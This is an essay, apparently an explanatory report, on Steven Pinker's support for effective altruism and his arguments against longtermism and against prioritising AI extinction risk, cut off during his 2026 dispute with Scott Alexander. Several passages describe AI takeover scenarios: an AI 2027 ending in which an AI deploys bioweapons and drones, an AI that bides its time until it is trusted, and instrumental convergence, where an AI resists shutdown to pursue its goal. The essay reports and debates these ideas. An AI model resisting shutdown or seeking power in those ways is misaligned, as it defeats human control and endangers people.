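# Steven Pinker on effective altruism and its priority on AI risk

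## What Pinker supports in effective altruism, and why

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University who writes popular books on language, human nature and progress, including *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*. He has publicly supported effective altruism since 2015, but argues that some of its leading figures worry far too much about the distant future and about artificial intelligence causing human extinction.

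Effective altruism (EA) is a movement based on the idea that people should direct their giving and careers to where evidence and reason show they do the most good. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), the psychology researchers Schubert and Caviola date its emergence to around 2010. EA starts from the claim that charities differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar. In surveys Schubert and Caviola cite, experts estimated that the best charities are at least 100 times as effective as the average one. These estimates are not measurements, but even a much smaller gap would matter. The two researchers point out that nobody would pay $100,000 for a phone when a $1,000 one was on sale, yet donors accept a comparable loss all the time.

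Effective altruists call the broad problems they might work on cause areas. The main ones are global health and poverty, animal welfare, and threats to human survival. Results are easiest to count in global health. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives, a figure she takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of those saved were young children in poor countries, and the charities involved hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, or pay families to vaccinate their babies. Some people support such work by earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

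Threats to human survival come into the picture by way of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's leaders, explained it to Pinker's own students in a guest lecture early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In that lecture, MacAskill, in *Effective Altruism*, built the case on four premises:

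- People who live later matter as much, morally, as people alive now.
- There will probably be vast numbers of them. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and a typical mammal species would have some 800,000 years left at humanity's age.
- Present societies neglect them, since they cannot vote, bargain or sue.
- There are things people can do today that would make the very long run go better.

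MacAskill regarded the last premise as the most controversial, and it is the one Pinker attacks. If it holds, an obvious target is existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. MacAskill did not think such a catastrophe likely, but he argued from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, so it is better than saving five people for certain. If the whole human future is at stake instead of 1,000 people, even a very small chance of saving it can outweigh almost anything else a donor might do.

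### Endorsements from 2015 to 2021

Pinker's best-known statement about effective altruism is a blurb for MacAskill's 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, which MacAskill's website reprints. He called effective altruism "one of the great new ideas of the 21st century" and defined it as efforts that help people "rather than making you feel good or helping you show off". That definition contains most of the psychological argument he later made at length.

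Besides praising a book, Pinker recommended on Twitter on 30 September 2016 that people join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He also became faculty advisor to Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism, whose *Board of Advisors* page carries his biography. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) listed EA with data journalism, Bayesian forecasting (updating numerical predictions as evidence comes in) and evidence-based medicine. He wrote in chapter 22 that such movements had "a vast potential to enhance human welfare", but that the wider culture had been slow to see it.

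Pinker seems to value effective altruism as a way of applying reason to philanthropy. Around 2019 Harvard students asked him to teach a course on effective altruism. He was tempted, but thought the subject too narrow and made it a module in a course on rationality, which he later turned into a book. The course description, *Rationality* (2020), lists philanthropy with sport, policing, psychotherapy and development aid as practices that better reasoning might improve, and marks effective altruism as "a major focus". The syllabus also pointed students to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill set up, so the course introduced them to the movement's longtermist wing. In October 2020 Pinker gave a talk on how moral psychology can be used to "critique and defend" effective altruism, according to Harvard Medical School's notice for *Moral Psychology and Effective Altruism* (2020).

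### Why good intentions need a measure of results

Pinker gave his reasons most fully in *Effective Altruism*, a Harvard Political Review interview by Tarun Timalsina that Pinker's website (2021) dates to 25 May 2021. He began by saying that people are altruistic but have many motives for it, some of them ulterior. Giving makes people look generous, he said, which wins them friends and partners.

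Pinker spoke of "conspicuous sacrifices" that persuade our peers we are trustworthy and "don't necessarily do anyone any good". A gift can serve this purpose if it costs the giver something and others can see it. Donors therefore cannot tell whether their money worked from other people's approval or the glow that comes with it, and need an outside check, such as deaths averted or incomes raised. Pinker saw two jobs for effective altruism: telling people who already want results where to find them, and spreading the value that philanthropy ought to aim at results.

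His example was the soup kitchen. Because talent and energy are scarce, he argued, it makes little sense for a highly educated person to ladle soup when she could donate enough to hire far more people to do it. He gave no figures, but suppose a lawyer takes home $200 an hour and the kitchen can hire staff for $20. If she volunteers for three hours, the kitchen gains three hours of work. If she spends those hours working for a client and donates the $600, the kitchen gains thirty, though her neighbours don't see her helping.

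The arithmetic works only if she can earn money by working extra hours. Many salaried people can't, so volunteering at the kitchen on a free Saturday doesn't reduce what they can donate. The example is also narrower than Pinker's principle, because it compares two ways of supporting the same kitchen. A donor who fully followed the principle would ask whether the $600 should go to a soup kitchen in a rich country at all.

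### The evidence on praise and effectiveness

Pinker offered no experiments in the interview, but several groups of psychologists have tested claims close to his. The closest in spirit is *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* by Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020), which uses evolutionary game theory to explain why people give so much but take so little care over what their giving achieves. Burum and colleagues argue that people give social rewards for behaviour that is well defined and easy to observe. Effectiveness is neither, so donors get no social reward for it and have evolved, genetically or culturally, to ignore it. This account differs from those that blame the limits of human thought and feeling, such as donors' failure to grasp large numbers or their weak feeling for distant strangers.

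They ran five experiments. Two found that donors were more sensitive to effectiveness when the help went to themselves or their families, which is evidence against the view that people simply can't reason about effectiveness. The other three found that people who reward donors did not adjust their rewards for effectiveness, or for other things that are hard to observe, such as how much the donor gave.

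The results on donors support the reputational theory less strongly than they support the claim that people can reason about impact when they want to. A parent who cares more about her own child than about a stranger's would also take more trouble over her child's treatment, even with no audience. The experiments on rewarders bear more directly on Pinker's point because they show that the incentive is missing.

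*Moral signaling through donations of money and time* (Johnson and Park, 2021) reports a close parallel to the soup kitchen example. People judge donors of time more praiseworthy than donors of money, even when both give up comparable resources, and even though they accept that gifts of money help more people. In one of the comparisons, shown in slides from the University of Bath, Megan volunteers to help build houses for villagers in Nepal, while Kate donates money for it. Johnson and Park's explanation differs a little from Pinker's. They propose that observers take a gift of time as a sign of emotional investment in the cause, so the volunteer gets credit for seeming to care, in addition to any credit for sacrifice.

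The findings on sacrifice are not fully consistent. The Bath slides summarize a series of experiments as showing that moral praise "tracks costs, not benefits", and Nemirow's Harvard dissertation, *The Sacrifice Halo* (2022), starts from the hypothesis that people earn esteem for their sacrifices as well as for the benefits they produce. But if observers rewarded sacrifice as such, they should reward bigger donations, and Burum and colleagues found that they did not. Perhaps observers respond to a sacrifice only when it is obvious. Pinker's conclusion holds either way, because it requires only that praise be a poor guide to impact.

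There is even some evidence that people think less of donors who care about impact. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* reports seven studies in which people saw donors who deliberated about cost-effectiveness as less moral, and as less desirable company, than donors who empathised. Participants expected this penalty, and when researchers drew attention to reputation, participants leaned towards causes that stirred more empathy but did less good per dollar.

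This bias can be reduced. Johnson (2018), in *Dimensions of Altruism*, found that people take effectiveness into account when they see a costly, useless act side by side with a cheap, useful one. This supports Pinker's case, since effective altruists spend much of their time making such comparisons. But information alone may not change much. The Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw evidence of cost-effectiveness and chose between their favourite charity and a highly effective one. Eighty-two per cent stayed with their favourite. The researchers had more success when they let donors keep a favourite and offered larger matching funds for effective choices, and a website on that model raised over $1.5 million in its first 14 months. Informing people therefore seems to have less potential than the other job Pinker assigned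 to effective altruism.

### Which causes, and which careers

When Timalsina asked which cause was most urgent, Pinker chose global public health, "because that's where a dollar can go the furthest". He also said that health and wealth improve each other, because sick people can't work as well and richer countries can afford better medicine.

Pinker ranked causes by how much a donation adds rather than by the size of the problem. He thought climate change could harm billions of people but was a poor object for charity, because the remedy lies in cheap clean energy and policies such as carbon pricing, where individual sacrifice makes little difference. This argument is hasty, because donors can pay for energy research or for campaigns on carbon pricing, and Schubert and Caviola count political advocacy among the ordinary methods of effective altruism. Pinker was also sceptical of spending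 on the risk of runaway AI.

Pinker called animal suffering "certainly a worthy target". He reasoned that other animals have the brain circuits that produce pain in humans, so we know that they suffer. He was less sure how far this concern should extend. Nobody knows how simple a nervous system can be and still produce pain, so it is unclear whether oysters and cockroaches feel it. People cannot rescue every squirrel from every hawk, but he found it morally dubious to dismiss such deaths as nature's way. He also thought it incoherent to treat every conscious creature as equally deserving of help. He offered no solution, and suspected that reason has limits on questions like this.

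Timalsina raised the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for taking Wall Street jobs in order to donate large sums. Pinker thought it "not a bad argument", provided the job was not itself indefensible, like getting teenagers to smoke or flooding a country with guns. He saw merit in using one's talent to add as much economic value as possible and giving away the proceeds. He assumed that a high salary reflects value added, which is a large assumption, particularly about finance. His condition also concerns what a business sells more than how honestly someone runs it, and this gap mattered once the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

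### What he grants the critics

Timalsina raised two related objections: that effective altruism is too cold and unnatural to catch on, and that biology limits how selfless people can be. Pinker saw some merit in both. He called it a waste of time to ask large numbers of people to give as much to other people's children as to their own, or to live at a basic standard and give away the rest, and said such demands would "discredit the movement". He argued instead that most people could give a good deal more than they do, and that whatever they give might as well go where it works.

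This narrows the idea. A strict utilitarian could reply that an obligation is no weaker just because few people will meet it. But Pinker was discussing what a movement can usefully demand, and he said little about what morality requires of a rich person.

Pinker conceded more to critics who say that effective altruists neglect politics and institutions. He said that some 1.25 billion people had escaped extreme poverty in thirty years, mostly because of growth in countries such as China, Bangladesh and Vietnam, which invested in education and public goods and opened up markets. Charity had played a far smaller part, he said. But a donor has to decide what the next dollar can do, and Pinker held that "at the margins, philanthropy can save lives as well". He wanted effective altruists to give and also to support policies that promote growth. Some already fund political work of that kind. Olvera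 describes the movement as the first big funder of the American campaign to build more housing.

### The "lower-case" version

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent defender of both effective altruism and the concern about AI, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, written on 26 September, Pinker (2026) declined but expressed immense admiration for Alexander. He wrote that they agreed on almost everything, including a commitment to rationality and effective altruism, "at least in their original, lower-case versions".

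Pinker apparently still holds to the idea but now keeps his distance from the capitalised movement. His tone has changed since 2021, when he described his doubts about AI risk as "a different emphasis within the bigger tent". The word "original" goes further, implying that the movement has left behind its founding idea, which Pinker still holds.

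## The argument against planning for the far future

Longtermists start from a calculation about how much of human history may still lie ahead. An early and extreme version is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even assuming only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, it puts the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives for every second that settlement is delayed.

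Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, concluded that safety matters more than speed, despite this apparent reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, at least for a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible.

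### The longtermist calculation

The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill later made a more careful case, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), that doesn't require anyone to leave Earth. They argued that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They thought any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives was at least 10^24 (a trillion trillion), but they also tried a far lower figure of 100 trillion, or ten billion people per century for 10,000 centuries. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same total from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

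Suppose a $1 billion programme cut the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, it would save a million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill compare such projects with bednets, which saved a life for about $4,000 on GiveWell's 2020 figures. At that price, $1 billion would save about 250,000 people. The first programme would therefore save four times as many lives in expectation, although it would almost certainly make no difference.

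Greaves and MacAskill estimated the expected lives saved by $100 spent in several ways:

| Use of $100 | If 100 trillion lives lie ahead | If 10^24 lives lie ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 trillion |

Everything beats bednets by an enormous margin if 10^24 lives lie ahead, but only the AI work does if the number is 100 trillion, and that work has the weakest evidence of the four. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged having no hard quantitative evidence on AI safety work. They assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one per cent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 per cent, they noted, bednets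 would be the better choice. They considered numbers that low unreasonable, but granted that the issue is contentious.

### Pinker's objection in 2021 and 2023

In his 2021 interview with the Harvard Political Review, Pinker said that "our ignorance increases exponentially the farther out we go", because people respond to the consequences of every action and their responses have further consequences. He called this "a garden of forking paths" and thought there was little chance of knowing what would do good beyond a decade or two. He made exceptions for climate change, because the physics is fairly simple, and for nuclear weapons, because their purpose is to kill on a massive scale.

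He put the objection more strongly in December 2023, in Quillette's *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*. If ten things can happen tomorrow, he said, and each can lead to ten more, and each of those to another ten, then confidence in any particular scenario "should be infinitesimal". In his view, longtermists ignore this because they can always imagine stakes large enough to offset a minuscule probability. He called this reasoning "a recipe for believing in anything" and blamed it for the view that rogue AI deserves more worry than famines or climate change, which would leave survivors, and for proposals to put a remnant of humanity in bunkers or spaceships.

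In 2021, Pinker doubted that anyone can foresee what an action will do. By 2023, he had also made a claim about how probable any scenario can be and objected to multiplying tiny probabilities by limitless stakes.

Philosophers call this complaint the problem of fanaticism, and it is serious. The largest future that Greaves and MacAskill list, a Milky Way full of digital minds, contains 10^45 lives. A one in 10^30 chance of securing it would be worth 10^15 lives in expectation, thousands of times the number of people who have ever lived. Yet nobody can tell a chance of one in 10^30 from one in 10^40, or from zero. Greaves and MacAskill described their treatment of very small probabilities as a controversial assumption that their argument may need.

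### Counting the branches

Pinker's claim about probability is weaker. Three steps with ten outcomes each produce 1,000 paths. Their probabilities must add up to one, so they average one in 1,000, and Pinker is right that nobody should bet much on any particular path. But someone who fears extinction is usually worried about all the paths that lead to it. If all 1,000 paths are equally likely and 300 of them end in the same kind of disaster, the probability of that disaster is 30 per cent, even though each of those paths has a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Each of the other 700 is just as improbable, so Pinker's reasoning would count equally against every particular path in which humanity survives.

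Adding more steps doesn't strengthen Pinker's argument, because the number of possible paths doesn't show what share of them end in disaster. Ten steps would produce ten billion paths, and that share could still be 30 per cent, 3 per cent or zero.

Pinker's exception for climate change illustrates that distance in time matters less to forecasting than his rule of a decade or two implies. Nobody can forecast the weather in Boston on a particular day in 2080, but the planet gets warmer on nearly every path where people keep adding carbon dioxide to the air. That warming can be forecast because very different paths lead to similar outcomes.

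The branching argument is still a good reason to distrust detailed stories. Pinker (2026) begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with one from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI in mid-2030 releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. If a story has five such details, and each has an even chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about three per cent, though a reader who finds it vivid may well guess higher.

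Pinker had warned about this in *Enlightenment Now*. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a blogger quotes his remark that people may consider two scenarios equally probable if they are equally easy to imagine. The blogger replies that scholars of catastrophic risk know about this error and systematically try to avoid it. No doubt they do, but people can know about a bias and still fall into it.

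Pinker has a better argument than the branching one, though he sometimes mixes the two. In remarks reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI build "a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Such a chain can make a whole category of disaster improbable, not just one story about it. Suppose AI could wipe out humanity only if four conditions all held. If each had a probability of 50 per cent given the earlier ones, the risk would be about six per cent. At 80 per cent each it would be 41 per cent, and at 20 per cent each it would be less than a fifth of one per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the conditions are and how likely each one is, and settling that takes arguments about AI rather than general remarks about the future.

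### Knowing whether an action helps

Pinker's 2021 point about foresight holds up better, and Greaves and MacAskill give a good example. They imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. He probably would not have thought of the benefits of science, which mattered far more.

They answer that some effects don't fade or scatter over time. They look for "persistent states", conditions that the world is likely to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would have almost no chance of evolving again. A donor who wants to prevent extinction this century therefore needs to know only whether her gift makes it less likely in the next few decades, without tracing the gift's consequences over thousands of years. This is a strong reply to Pinker because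 most of the forecasting then covers a period in which he thinks forecasting is sometimes possible.

Her donation could still raise the risk instead of lowering it. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But suppose it has a 55 per cent chance of reducing the risk and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 100 lives per $100 to ten, which is still 400 times better than bednets. A donor could have almost no idea whether she was helping or harming, and giving would still have the higher expected value. Pinker's complaint that longtermists make "no adjustment for our ignorance" is unfair to Greaves and MacAskill, who discuss several kinds of ignorance at length, but a method that gives this result ought to make people uneasy.

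The philosopher David Thorstad has raised more formal doubts about such estimates. One is that a project that gets humanity through this century secures the whole future only if nothing else destroys humanity afterwards. Suppose every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and contains ten billion lives. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of centuries after it is 1/r. A risk of 20 per cent gives five centuries and 50 billion lives, instead of 100 trillion. Using 50 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI, $100 saves 0.05 lives instead of 100, which is only twice as many as it would save if spent on bednets.

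To get back to 100 trillion lives, the risk would have to be about one in 10,000 per century. A longtermist who thinks the present century is very dangerous must therefore expect later ones to be very safe. They may be, if people settle other planets or learn to control their most dangerous technologies, but this is a forecast about thousands of years, and Pinker's doubts about foresight apply to it.

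Greaves and MacAskill could respond that they don't need to be confident, because even a one per cent chance of a safe future with 100 trillion people would add a trillion expected lives and raise the figure for AI to one life per $100. Large futures would then dominate the calculation again, and the result would depend on whether anyone has grounds for putting the chance at one per cent rather than 0.001 per cent.

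### Are the probabilities small?

Many people who worry about AI would say this argument doesn't apply to them, because they don't think the probability is tiny. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. If the risk is that high, the case for worrying about it doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

Alexander is not alone in taking the risk seriously. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Greaves and MacAskill cite an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, in which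 352 researchers gave a median estimate of five per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, presents "moods with decimal points" as Pinker's response to Alexander's odds. The criticism has some merit. Nobody has a record of past worlds that built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, so nobody can count how many of them survived. The experts also disagree widely, which is a reason to doubt their estimates. Alexander lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, at between 10 and 50 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, at about 80 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, says he isn't worried.

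The survey is also weaker evidence about extinction than its headline figure suggests, because its question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, and skill at building AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. People have reason to trust a weather forecaster if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, but no one can build up such a record on human extinction. Pinker made a related point in his September letter to Alexander, when he asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions. A bet on extinction fails that test because the winner could never collect.

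But Pinker relies on probabilities too. He wrote that Alexander's odds made extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and linked to a prediction market. That nomination is also a one-off event, though traders in such markets have a record on earlier elections. He has also praised Bayesian forecasting, which lets people put numbers on one-off events. And when he calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous", he is judging their probability without giving a number. If Alexander's 20 per cent only expresses a mood, the same is true of a sceptic's 0.01 per cent. An estimate can be vague without being low, and a donor deciding between AI safety and malaria has to act on some view of the odds.

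*Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker on the EA Forum, goes further and argues that uncertainty about a risk adds to the reason for concern. This is true in some cases. Suppose a donor trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the risk at ten per cent while the other puts it at 0.01 per cent. The average is about five per cent, which is half the higher estimate but 500 times the lower one. However, averaging also lets anyone with a frightening theory and a confident manner push the figure up, which raises a milder version of Pinker's worry about believing in anything, so donors would need reasons to trust the forecasters before averaging their estimates.

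### The case without future generations

Pinker does want the world to prevent some catastrophes. He told Quillette that people should work out how to avoid all-out nuclear war because "it would really suck if it happened in this decade", not merely in centuries or millennia. The same reasoning applies to any danger that could kill people now alive, and it doesn't require accepting longtermism.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if only existing people count, extinction would shorten their lives by an average of perhaps 40 years. He judged this roughly as bad as poverty, hunger and disease, and so a very important concern but not an overriding one. He added that people who might live long enough to enjoy advanced technology would also have a reason to want it soon. A person who cares only about the present generation might therefore accept some risk from AI in exchange for faster medical progress,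 whereas Bostrom's total utilitarian would always choose safety.

Whether AI safety beats bednets on this basis depends heavily on the disputed probabilities. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent instead of 0.1, in line with the survey, and $1 billion still prevents one per cent of catastrophes, the cost falls to $125 per life, far less than with bednets. Both calculations slightly overstate the value of the AI work, since many of those eight billion people would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

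Effective altruists have made similar calculations. In the online discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, one participant calculated that cutting existential risk by a percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, even if future generations are given no weight. But the discussion also includes a guess that cutting the risk by another percentage point might cost $100 billion or more. At $100 billion, this would be a little more than twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. That advantage is respectable if the guesses are right, but it could easily vanish if they are wrong, and it is much smaller than the advantage longtermists get by counting future lives.

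The extinction in *AI 2027* happens in 2030, well within the decade or two that Pinker thought people could sometimes plan for. His doubts about the far future therefore don't settle whether altruists should spend money on AI risk. To reject that spending, he has to show that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, or that the money would do little to stop it.

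## Why he thinks AI extinction risk is a poor use of altruism

Pinker mainly argues that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, and his view of how altruists should spend their money and talent follows from that. His case is spread over *Enlightenment Now* and several later interviews and letters, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity are implausible.
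2. Money and talent spent on preventing them are lost to real problems.
3. Warnings of extinction do harm of their own, because they make people despair.
4. Altruists should therefore not make AI extinction risk a priority.

All three premises go back to 2018, when Pinker gave existential threats a chapter of *Enlightenment Now*. He called the fear of AI a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug", a phrase that *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* quotes. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers everywhere would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years fixing the code, and people still argue about how much of that work was necessary. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly favour Pinker.

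### Why he finds the scenarios implausible

Pinker thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to work out how to reach a goal, and that ability doesn't supply the goal. Evolution made humans crave status and power, but engineers have no reason to build those cravings into a tool. He has mocked the idea of a machine with an "alpha-male lust for domination". A reader singled out the phrase in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, an online discussion of his 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

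He also sees intelligence as a set of mechanisms, each good at certain problems, rather than a single power that can grow without limit. All of these mechanisms depend on facts that somebody has to gather by observation and experiment. "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law," he wrote in 2018, meaning that knowledge doesn't double every couple of years as the number of transistors on a chip long did. He also thinks a machine that wrecked everything to achieve one goal would be stupid. His usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses the whole world, people included, as raw material. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he answered an attack by Torres, who studies existential risk. He argued that nobody would build a machine with that single goal, and that complex technologies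 come with safeguards.

The standard reply to the point about ambition is that an AI could seek power without loving it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and hard to reach once somebody has switched the system off. An AI trying to cure a disease would therefore have a reason to resist being shut down, even without anything like a male ego. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. One participant in the online discussion, a self-described "huge fan," was saddened that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with the idea.

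Pinker's claim that a single-minded machine would be stupid is also hard to reconcile with his claim that ambition doesn't come from intelligence. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal and pursue it well. Humans would consider it foolish, but it wouldn't share their standards. Pinker can answer that engineers choose the goals and would notice a bad one during testing. That may be right, but the argument then depends on how well engineers can specify and check an AI's goals, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

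His point about safeguards has a similar weakness, since safeguards have often come after accidents, and nobody could learn from an extinction. The *Titanic* sailed in 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and the disaster led shipping nations to agree in 1914 on places for everyone. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Zach Freitas-Groff argued that AI safety is largely compatible with Pinker's own view of progress. Pinker believes that people solve problems by applying knowledge to them, and safety researchers could reasonably say they are doing the same.

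Pinker's argument about observation and experiment is stronger. A machine can't deduce all of biology just by thinking, and the need to run experiments would slow it down and give people time to notice what it was doing. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI becomes all-powerful overnight. It is a weaker objection to *AI 2027*, where the AI first cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe they have made it safe. By then it would have had plenty of time to run experiments with human help.

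In his emails of March 2023 to the political writer Richard Hanania, Pinker complained more broadly that discussions of extinction by AI were "unmoored from" evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and "real AI", according to *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. The charge about "real AI" is hard to defend, because AI researchers know real AI, and many of those in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites took the danger seriously, though they may be wrong.

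### What the money and talent could do instead

Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* that humanity has limited money, brainpower and capacity for worry, and that adding exotic dangers to people's concerns makes them feel less urgency about climate change and nuclear war. By 2023 he was applying this argument to effective altruists, accusing them of moving on from fighting malaria to dreaming of filling the galaxy with digital minds.

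Freitas-Groff shared the concern about resources but thought that it "begs the question", since society should spend money on AI if and only if it is a serious risk. He is right that the concern depends on whether the risk is serious, but even if it is, a donor still has to ask what else the money could do.

Greaves and MacAskill used a figure of $4,000 for each life saved by bednets. At that rate, moving $100 million from bednets to AI safety means that about 25,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. To make up for that, the AI work would have to cut the risk of extinction by about three in a million, counting only the eight billion people now alive. That reduction is small, but nobody can measure whether a project has achieved it, while a charity can count bednets and the children who sleep under them.

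It is harder to put a dollar value on talent. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. In September Tsimerman announced plans for a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers, a leading mathematician, reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets would cost about $32 billion.

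The 0.1 per cent is only a supposition, and Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably achieve far more than better theory, especially in the short term. But the argument holds even if the estimate is much too high. If the mathematicians cut the risk by one in a million instead, they would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets would cost $32 million.

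Tsimerman's move also took nothing away from global health, because he had been doing pure mathematics. Another of his reasons for leaving was that he didn't see much future for the kind of research he enjoyed. The second premise holds only where people or money would otherwise have gone to something better, so it is strongest for funders who choose between bednets and AI safety, and for altruistic graduates who might have made a career in either. It is much weaker for a mathematician or software engineer who would never have considered public health.

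Gowers joined the new institute's advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman. Until recently his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change, as it might be Pinker's, but he didn't know how worried he should be about AI and wanted more people to think about it. Such uncertainty can justify paying for research into whether the danger is real, even for someone who suspects it isn't. Freitas-Groff likewise asked only for "at least some amount of resources, even if modest". Pinker's premise is a reasonable objection to making AI the movement's top priority, but it doesn't follow that the movement should spend almost nothing on it.

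### Whether alarm does harm

The third premise, that predictions of doom discourage people from acting, could matter even if extinction research cost nothing. Pinker complained in *Enlightenment Now* that few writers on technological risk consider the "cumulative psychological effects of the drumbeat of doom". He argued that people who think humanity is finished have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook was bleak and that people should therefore focus on themselves and their loved ones.

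That survey is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The majority figure means little without the same figure for people who expected civilisation to survive, since many optimists also put their families first. Even if pessimists agreed more often, the warnings may not be the reason, because gloomy or selfish people may be more inclined to believe in doom. The question also wasn't about AI and didn't measure whether anyone gave less to charity.

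Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* disputes that writers on risk have ignored the psychology. Torres points to their own book, in which they stress how much good the future could hold and defend "conditional optimism", the economist Paul Romer's term for the view that people can expect things to go well if they do something about the dangers. Tsimerman seems to have responded to fear in that spirit. He is only one man, and an unusual one, but his case shows that a warning that leaves some people hopeless can move others to work.

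*Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* makes the more basic objection that Pinker offers no way to weigh the harm of alarm against the harm of a possible catastrophe. Doctors know that a cancer diagnosis can cause depression, but they still tell patients who have cancer, because treatment depends on it. Whether the distress is worth causing depends on how likely the disease is and whether anyone can treat it. The third premise therefore depends on the first, much as the second does. Pinker has become more cautious about the third premise, at least in the subtitle of his September 2026 letter, which says that doomerism "may be counterproductive". He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that AI is likely to exterminate humanity, though many of the people given this label reject it.

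### The quarrel with Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. He offered to meet Pinker "anywhere, anytime". In a second post that day he accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks, including suggestions that people fear AI because they are male and that they cannot be trusted because they lead unconventional lives.

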